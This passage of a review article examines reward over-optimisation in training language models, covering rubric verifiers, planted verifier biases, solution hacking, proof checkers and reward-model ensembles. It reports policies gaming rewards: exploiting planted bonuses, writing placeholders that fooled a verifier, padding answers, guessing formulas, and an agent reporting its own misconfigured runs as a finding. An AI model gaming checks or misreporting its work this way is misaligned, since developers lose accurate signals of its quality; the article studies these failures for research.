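| Accepting a related idea, or the right general topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the effect on frequency, and the answer describes the effect on the size of the swing |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better verifier seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. However, GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller version of it sorted the errors by kind, which may have made the proportions look more alike than they are.

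The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared each grader with science experts who had marked criteria as passed or failed. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier 80.1 and the weak one 74.5. By this measure the weak verifier is worse, but there is no reason to trust the panel over the strong verifier. Some of the 19–28 per cent of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong science run may therefore have been deserved.

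*Judging the Judges* (2026) also finds that the choice of judge affects the trained policy when the rubric stays the same. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic and argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. But it evaluates results with a stronger verifier that applies the same kind of criteria, and it acknowledges that agreement with this verifier does not establish correctness.

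### A measure that needs no panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

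If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same thing without seeing the rubric as it would if the rubric were visible.

In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak verifiers, both stalled or reversed partway through training. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

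In science, including the rubric in the untrained model's prompt raised its score from the panel from 0.30 to 0.65. Training with the weak verifier raised the score without the rubric by only a few hundredths. The model could apparently already produce much of the required content but did not include it without seeing the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the model from the strong medical run with the same model before training, on 500 prompts. Using the rubric, a panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Errors by the training verifier cannot explain this contradiction, because the panel, not the verifier, applied the rubric in this comparison.

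Without the rubric, the judges also rated both models from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be wrong. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and under 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the model being trained satisfied more of the presence criteria (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the others, and its answers became almost three times as long.

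Criteria that reward presence can still reward correctness. Almost half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a model can earn that credit only by stating the right fact. But false statements elsewhere in the answer lower the score only slightly. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, it also tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false did not change. It seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. At a constant error rate of 10 per cent, an answer with 10 claims contains one false claim on average, and an answer with 25 contains two or three.

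The effect was milder in science. After training with the strong verifier, the model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model when judged without the rubric, and its overall rating fell by 0.31 points. With the weak verifier the rating fell by 1.65 points, so the better verifier prevented most of the decline.

These results call for caution, partly because the judges were language models with no answer key. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have favoured the original model's shorter answers. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also did not test whether adding more penalties to the rubrics would help, and they describe their explanation as correlational.

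They also repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They call the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's larger share of penalties. But the model was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings did not see them, so the smaller fall must have another cause, perhaps the questions.

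*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which reversing the rubric's criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it gradually. An incomplete rubric is therefore much better than a wrong one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the disagreement between judges with the rubric and judges without it, and questions whether scores for separate criteria should be added up. When they are, points for extra content can make up for false statements, as answer C showed.

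### Planting known biases in the verifier

Developers rarely know which biases their verifier has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases of their own so that they could watch a policy discover them. In their testbed, CHERRL, the policy receives

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score comes from an LLM judge applying the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it does not. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each feature on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of medical questions.

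The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. This could lower the model's scores substantially. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if successful answers already had it. The researchers measured this early in training with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to success. The ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three runs where exploitation began by step 116, but only 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs, where it began after step 450. The researchers attribute this to training on the task itself, which makes some features more common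 and so gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus.

Six runs are a small sample, and none used scientific questions. If the pattern holds in science, policies should be quickest to exploit a verifier's bias toward features that good answers share, such as technical vocabulary and carefully defined symbols. Human readers are also least likely to find these features suspicious.

The researchers built an AI agent to detect when exploitation starts. Without seeing the planted bonus, it reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and tests possible shortcuts. It found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed it in three of the runs.

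### Rewriting the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives a policy a fixed target, so some developers add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry example. Someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

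In their method, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. Some of these penalise habits that the original rubric missed, such as listing too many things. The researchers prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the verifier marks every criterion correctly, so it does not cover GPT-4o-mini's errors.

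They trained a small Qwen model on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with rubrics written by experts. They then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

| Training | Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 34.5% |
| Fixed rubrics written by experts | 36.2% |
| The same rubrics plus new criteria | 38.1% |

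This test measures correctness directly, and scores did not fall. But it has only 198 questions, so the two kinds of rubric differ by about four answers, which could easily be chance. The same study found that LLM graders agreed with people less on expert science than on general questions.

Comparing answers cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, so Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, gave their rubric writer outside information. They trained a model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searched the web on each question and wrote criteria from what it found. During training, it added criteria for new strengths and weaknesses, including penalties for reward hacking. For example, it could penalise copying passages word for word, which is an easy way to make citations match their sources.

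The added criteria improved the average score by up to two points over the initial search-based rubrics alone, and the advantage grew with training. The benchmarks were also mostly scored with rubrics, so the improvement may not all be in accuracy. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when the rubric and policy change together, they can reinforce each other's errors and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to prevent this by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require.

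Yang and colleagues keep the same criteria but ignore a random selection of them at each training step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time. This works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are absent only one time in eight, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria together. In the science run where the stronger judge's score had fallen by 21.5 points, ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points, which is still large.

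### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors matter most among the answers it scores highest. They start from the reweighting rule, in which an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the original policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a strength of 10, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.3 nats, the trained policy draws 63 per cent of its answers from the top tenth and fewer than 1 per cent from the bottom half. Misordering the bottom half therefore does almost no harm, but reversing the order of the top tenth makes the policy favour the worst answers in that group.

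Ordinary rubrics work poorly in this region because good answers often meet every criterion and tie. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of very good answers from stronger models and write criteria to separate them. In a case involving a patient with serious symptoms, one new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors. The original rubrics picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3 per cent of the time, and rubrics refined on four varied pairs did so 47.9 per cent of the time. Training on the refined rubrics gave better results in health and finance and made over-optimisation begin much later, but did not prevent it. The study did not include science, and it judged the rubrics by a model's preferences rather than by correctness. If GPT-4.1 preferred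 an impressive but wrong answer, refining the rubric would help the policy to write more answers like that one.

### Rubrics for research plans

A research plan has no answer key, and carrying it out may take months. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues had a language model read published papers and extract from each one a research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan should include. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then wrote plans without seeing the rubric, and a frozen copy of the same model used the rubric to grade them. A plan earned a point for each item it included, provided that the relevant part avoided general faults such as vagueness. The researchers penalised plans of more than 750 words because early versions had become very long.

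Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing a model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after its training. They judged 84 per cent of the rubric items to be necessary for a good plan.

| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
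| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can improve what experts think of a plan, although the training also produced plans that the experts considered needlessly complicated. The frozen grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as decreasingly so. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge after about 120 steps, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100, so the experts evaluated a model whose training stopped before the clearest signs of over-optimisation.

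The experts who expected better results from the trained model's plans were making a prediction, because nobody carried out the plans. Si and colleagues collected the same kind of prediction about AI-written ideas, and the average score for effectiveness dropped sharply after they had researchers test the ideas.

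## Does rewarding checkable answers solve the problem?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers to the spring question instead of a person choosing between them. It checks each final formula against a reference formula and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Answer A gets 0 because of its sign error, however good its headings are, and the cramped answer B gets 1. For code, the reward comes from running tests, and for a formal proof it comes from a proof checker.

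This kind of reward works well where it applies. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on contest mathematics, rewards from their answer checker led to higher accuracy than either of the judged rewards. Models now do extremely well on questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

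The training procedure hardly changes. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out, RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means. In both, the score often arrives only once, at the end. If an answer y to a question x has H tokens, and r_t is the reward for token t, then

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H = R(x, y)

because every term except the last is zero. With a final-answer check, R depends only on the formula at the end, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward.

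### What a proof checker guarantees

Requiring a formal proof prevents a model from earning reward by guessing the answer. Lean, the best-known system for writing formal proofs, is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, a statement and a proof. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so tone and presentation don't affect the result. A policy might still exploit a bug in the core program or add its own conclusion as an axiom, but developers can catch an added axiom by listing the axioms that the proof uses.

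By late 2026, this kind of checking had reached major open problems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed a day later. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The theorem is about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Lean confirmed the local smoothing proof after it had been written. When a proof checker supplies the reward, it checks every attempt during training.

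The guarantee covers only the statement as written. For the spring, a formal statement might assume that m, k and b are positive, that b² < 4mk, and that the position x obeys

m x″ + b x′ + k x = 0

The Lean statement would then be that the weight passes its resting point at intervals of π/ω, where ω is the frequency in answer B. Suppose the person writing it also assumes, by mistake, that b is negative, perhaps because a textbook used the opposite sign. This contradicts the assumption that b is positive, and any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would also accept a proof of answer A's formula.

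An error in a definition can be harder to spot. A formal version of VP ≠ VNP has to define what counts as a calculation. If the definition left out some methods of calculating, the proof could be valid but the theorem would be weaker than the original conjecture. Experts therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, though they no longer have to check the proof. This leaves much less to human judgement, especially for a well-known conjecture whose wording many people can inspect.

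When a proof checker supplies the reward, a policy that translates the question into Lean itself could earn the reward by proving an easier statement. A formal proof also cannot establish that a real spring obeys the equation. For example, air resistance at high speed grows roughly with the square of the speed, which the term b x′ does not describe.

### Right answers by invalid shortcuts

Suppose a policy has partly learned the spring formula and checks only that its version gives the familiar √(k/m) when there is no friction. The formulas in answers A and B both pass, because they differ only in the sign of a term that vanishes when b = 0. If the policy picks the right sign by chance, a final-answer check gives it full reward.

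The reweighting rule multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so training doesn't change the ratio of derived right answers to those reached by shortcuts. The table uses invented starting shares and a strength of 3.

| Problem | Derived and right | Shortcut and right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% → 60% | 10% → 30% | 70% → 10% |
| Harder | 1% → 7% | 9% → 62% | 90% → 31% |

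Accuracy on the harder problem rises from 10 to 69 per cent, but nine in ten of the right answers still come from shortcuts. The rule treats each question separately, but in real training a habit that succeeds on one question can spread to others, so the share from shortcuts may rise or fall.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often models take such shortcuts on difficult science and mathematics problems. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the right answer but, at an essential step, using a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was designed to test. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81 per cent metal by mass, recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it matched, and stopped. It did not calculate the figures for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent), which would have ruled them out. In physics,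 about two-thirds of the hacks involved guessing a formula.

The researchers had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by three leading models, with one expert judging each solution. The sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier AI auditor had flagged. The researchers used 180 of the labels to refine their instructions to AI judges and kept 120 for a final test. The resulting detector is a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own work, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must agree. The detector matched the experts on 75.4 per cent of solutions.

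They then applied it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. Of all solutions, right or wrong, the detector flagged 2.2 per cent for textbook problems, 28.3 per cent for competition problems and 37.4 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Part of this rise is due to the harder sets including results from weaker models. With only the strongest current version of each model family included, the figures are 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent.

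Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because on the labelled sample the detector missed 40 of 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. But if those error rates held everywhere, the detector would overstate the rate of hacking whenever the true rate was below about 30 per cent. The low figure for textbook problems shows that false alarms are rarer there. The rates from their earlier auditor rose when the researchers separately corrected for how they chose the sample, so an undercount is plausible but not certain.

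Some of the hacks may also be good science. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with that product. The researchers count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. However, a number has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the six primes together proves that the answer is right. The audit therefore counts both unsupported answers and well-supported answers reached by an unintended method as hacks, but only the unsupported answers are a problem for correctness.

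Models can avoid many shortcuts when told to. The researchers gave three models instructions that required a proper derivation and let them say they could not solve the problem. The strictest instructions lowered accuracy from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. A milder version reduced the share of flagged solutions from 22.3 to 12.6 per cent and left the share of correct, unflagged answers at about 35 per cent.

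Ren and colleagues suspect that RLVR itself encourages shortcuts, though they did not train any models to test this. A policy gets no reward for reporting that it cannot derive an answer, but a guess that is right one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1. In their comparison of successive versions, newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones, while the rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent over three versions and then rose to 35.2 per cent in version 4.8. People outside the companies cannot tell how much the reward contributed to these changes without knowing how the training changed.

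Rewarding the derivation as well as the answer could help, but it would again require a judge. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked thoroughly that a number was prime. The early auditor accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. A policy trained against such an auditor could learn to make more claims like this.

### Adding a final-answer check to a rubric

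Many scientific questions have a reference answer that no simple rule can check. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dr. SCI, a dataset of about a million science questions with reference answers. A program can check 461,000 by rule, because the answer is something like a number, an expression or a multiple-choice letter. The other 545,000 have prose answers, even after the researchers removed open-ended mathematics questions, most of which ask for proofs.

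Checking prose against a reference requires a language model, which brings back the problem of verifier errors. In an early run, the policy learned to write a meaningless placeholder instead of a final answer. On a question about crustacean larvae, the verifier quoted a sensible answer in place of the placeholder in its written reasoning, then marked the response correct. The researchers told the verifier to reject incomplete answers, but it still gave inaccurate rewards and the trained model got worse.

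Their solution combines a final-answer check with a rubric. OpenAI's o3 wrote an average of 14.5 criteria for each open-ended question, and a small Qwen3 model marks them and also compares the final answer with the reference. The reward is

R = (w_ans × j_ans + Σ wᵢjᵢ) / (w_ans + Σ wᵢ)

where each j is 1 if the answer passes that check and 0 if it does not. The final answer has a weight of 4. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes to avoid 0.9.

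The formula alone does not prevent a good rubric score from making up for a wrong final answer, although Chen and colleagues say it does. One of their examples, about the anatomy of archosaurs (the group that includes crocodiles and birds), has four essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and four mistakes to avoid. Together these are worth 11 points, and the final answer is worth another 4. If avoiding a mistake earns its full weight, an answer that fails only the final check still earns 11/15, or 0.73. The researchers mention an optional rule that would enforce correctness more firmly by generally keeping the reward below 0.5 unless the final answer is right.

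The same example shows that a reference answer can be questionable. The answer uses "plesiomorphies" for traits that distinguish archosaurs from other reptiles. A plesiomorphy is a trait inherited from an earlier ancestor, so biologists would normally use a different term here. A policy could lose reward for pointing this out. Ren and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of the benchmark problems in their expert-labelled sample had faults such as a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions.

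Chen and colleagues compared several rewards, starting from the same model each time. They used GPQA-Diamond and a version of it without the multiple-choice options.

| Reward | GPQA-Diamond | Open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| A model's comparison with the reference | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Rubric alone | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric and final-answer check | 50.8% | 23.6% |
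| Rule-checked questions only | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Rule-checked questions, plus open-ended ones with rubric and final-answer check | 54.2% | 24.9% |

Adding the final-answer check worked better than using the rubric alone, which had encouraged very long answers that collected partial credit. The best results came from using rule-checked and open-ended questions together. But GPQA-Diamond has so few questions that a two-point gap could be due to chance. The open-ended scores need particular caution because the paper reports both 16.3 and 24.6 per cent for what appears to be the same starting model.

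In the full project, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 63.2 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and 32.4 per cent on the open-ended version. Most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models' answers, which had brought it to 59.2 and 26.3 per cent before reinforcement learning began. *SciLENS* (2026) uses a similar combination to train agents that search the scientific literature, and adds criteria for whether the agents' conclusions follow from the sources they found.

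### Research without an answer key

A research project usually has no reference answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional credits for experiments. They completed nearly all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

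One task was to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

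These failures do not look like reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them. The researchers also consider whether AI reviews could serve as a reward for research. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but both final papers were poor, so the rejections don't show whether it can tell good papers from bad or simply rejects everything. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

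The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written text. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work. In the first round, in October, the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria that the group applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

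Newer models still fell short in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a model can do such work as well as an employee.

Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch traced the shortfall to the reward the models' developers used. Training on checkable answers may have done little to improve research judgement, but the models may also lack experience with long projects or lose track of their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main fault was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an early commitment to one idea.

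Another Epoch test suggests that a shortage of checkable results is not the whole explanation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had never seen. The agents could measure how well each attempt worked, and they spent thousands of dollars on experiments. Their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

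### Which parts of science can a program check?

A single project often contains both checkable and uncheckable work, so it makes more sense to divide science by task than by subject.

| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether the proof follows from the axioms | Whether the statement and definitions say what was meant |
| Solving a problem with a known answer | Whether the final answer matches | Whether the reference is right and the reasoning is valid |
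| Writing analysis code | Whether it passes its tests | Whether the tests are adequate and the method suits the data |
| Predicting an experiment | Whether the prediction matches the measurement | Whether the experiment measured the right thing |
| Explaining a result or planning a study | Some details, such as arithmetic | Most of what makes the explanation or plan good |

Predictions are the best prospect for extending this kind of reward beyond mathematics and code, because experiments can show whether they are right. Past experiments already provide many such answers, as in the study that trained a model on the known results of 6,000 pairs of research ideas. New experiments can take weeks or years, which is too slow for a training run that needs thousands of rewards an hour. For explanations and study designs, developers still have to train a reward model on people's judgements or use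 a model as the judge.

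## What reduces over-optimisation when the reward must be learned?

When no program can check an answer, developers can restrain the policy, improve the reward model, or improve the judgements that the reward model learns from. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert repeats a list of three sources of error from the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman: the reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly, it fits its own training examples too closely, and the policy trains too hard against it. The list takes people's preferences as the standard, so it omits the case where people prefer a wrong answer, which most of the remedies also fail to address.

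### KL penalties and early stopping

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main tool for limiting over-optimisation in practice. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several sizes and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the start, but stopping unpenalised training at that distance would have given the same gold reward. At the same distance, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward, so their proxy scores overstated their quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

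*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that a KL penalty does more than substitute for early stopping. The study compared methods on general instructions, with a small GPT-4.1 model as the judge, and used early stopping in every run. Training without a penalty still usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while a KL penalty worked "decently well". Gradient regularisation, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward, usually did better still. It also helped on school mathematics with known answers, where a small model had optimised mainly for a formatting bonus and become less accurate.

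A penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the two gaps, but it doesn't close either of them. It also does little about errors like answer A's, which the policy already makes often.

Early stopping has the same limits and also requires a way to tell when quality has peaked. In the self-grading experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, stopping at the peak of validation accuracy avoided the collapse, but the researchers had an answer key. Without one, experts would have to check the answers. Suppose about 70 per cent of answers are correct and a developer wants to detect a fall of two percentage points. For that fall to be twice the standard error, experts would have to check about 4,200 answers before the fall and another 4,200 after it. At 20 minutes per answer, that is 1,400 hours for each checkpoint tested, although using the same questions both times would reduce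 the number of answers needed.

Developers have tried easier ways to detect over-optimisation. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other for measurement. The two scores diverged as training changed the policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both models were built on the same pretraining data, so they may share errors and understate the problem. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 judged the results better than those from a KL penalty. Both signals target the modelling gap. If labellers in both halves of the data like headings, neither reward model will penalise them.

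Another option is to monitor accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 chose to release a version that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on chat benchmarks graded by language models. For science, this would work only if accuracy on checkable questions starts to fall at about the same time as accuracy on questions that can't be checked.

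### Fresh labels during training

As training changes the policy's answers, developers can collect comparisons of the new ones, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

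R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Optimising in k rounds, with fresh labels for each, is predicted to give βd log k more true reward than a single round. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels don't change the α term, so they don't reduce losses due to ordinary noise in the reward.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot hold for many rounds. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round peaks at a gold reward of 1.36. Four rounds over the same distance would give 3.24, and the peak would be four times as far out, with a gold reward of 5.4. If scores are normally distributed, the average answer at that peak would be better than all but about three in a hundred million of the original answers.

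Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model guided 6,000 training steps. After one round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats, but after four it stayed positive, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The formula also predicts shrinking gains, with the second round adding 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

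Pooling the labels from every round worked best. But even a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons avoided the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from more data. Fresh labels cover the kinds of answer the policy has begun to write.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy failed to recover from its early over-optimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous one, but also that each round is short. These rounds ran well past the first peak, so the experiment is not a fair test of the formula.

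Fresh labels can narrow the modelling gap, but the gold model supplied all the labels here, so the experiment did not test the judgement gap. With human labellers, that gap could widen from round to round. In the reading experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and a second round would ask them to label answers from that trained model.

### Ensembles of reward models

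If reward models make different mistakes, a group of them should be harder to exploit than one. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
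|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, and the models disagree | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, and the models agree | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

Both cautious rules reject the wrong answer that divides the models. None of the rules rejects the one that they all overrate.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, neither cautious rule led to a decline in gold reward, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the reward models' scores did lead to a decline with those labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Four or five models were enough, and their benefit added to the gains from larger reward models or more data.

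Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles using human preference data. They pretrained the same language model from scratch five times, so that their reward models could differ in what they had learned before seeing any preferences. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In one summarisation test, summaries selected by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, like the one Coste and colleagues used, and 90 per cent for an ensemble with varied pretraining.

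Even the varied ensembles had errors in common. About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary of a drug trial could earn such a reward by leaving out the size of the effect to avoid misstating it.

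Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, they may all extend the same trend. If longer answers were slightly better in the data, every member may score a very long answer highly, so the variance between their scores will be small even though the error is largest there.

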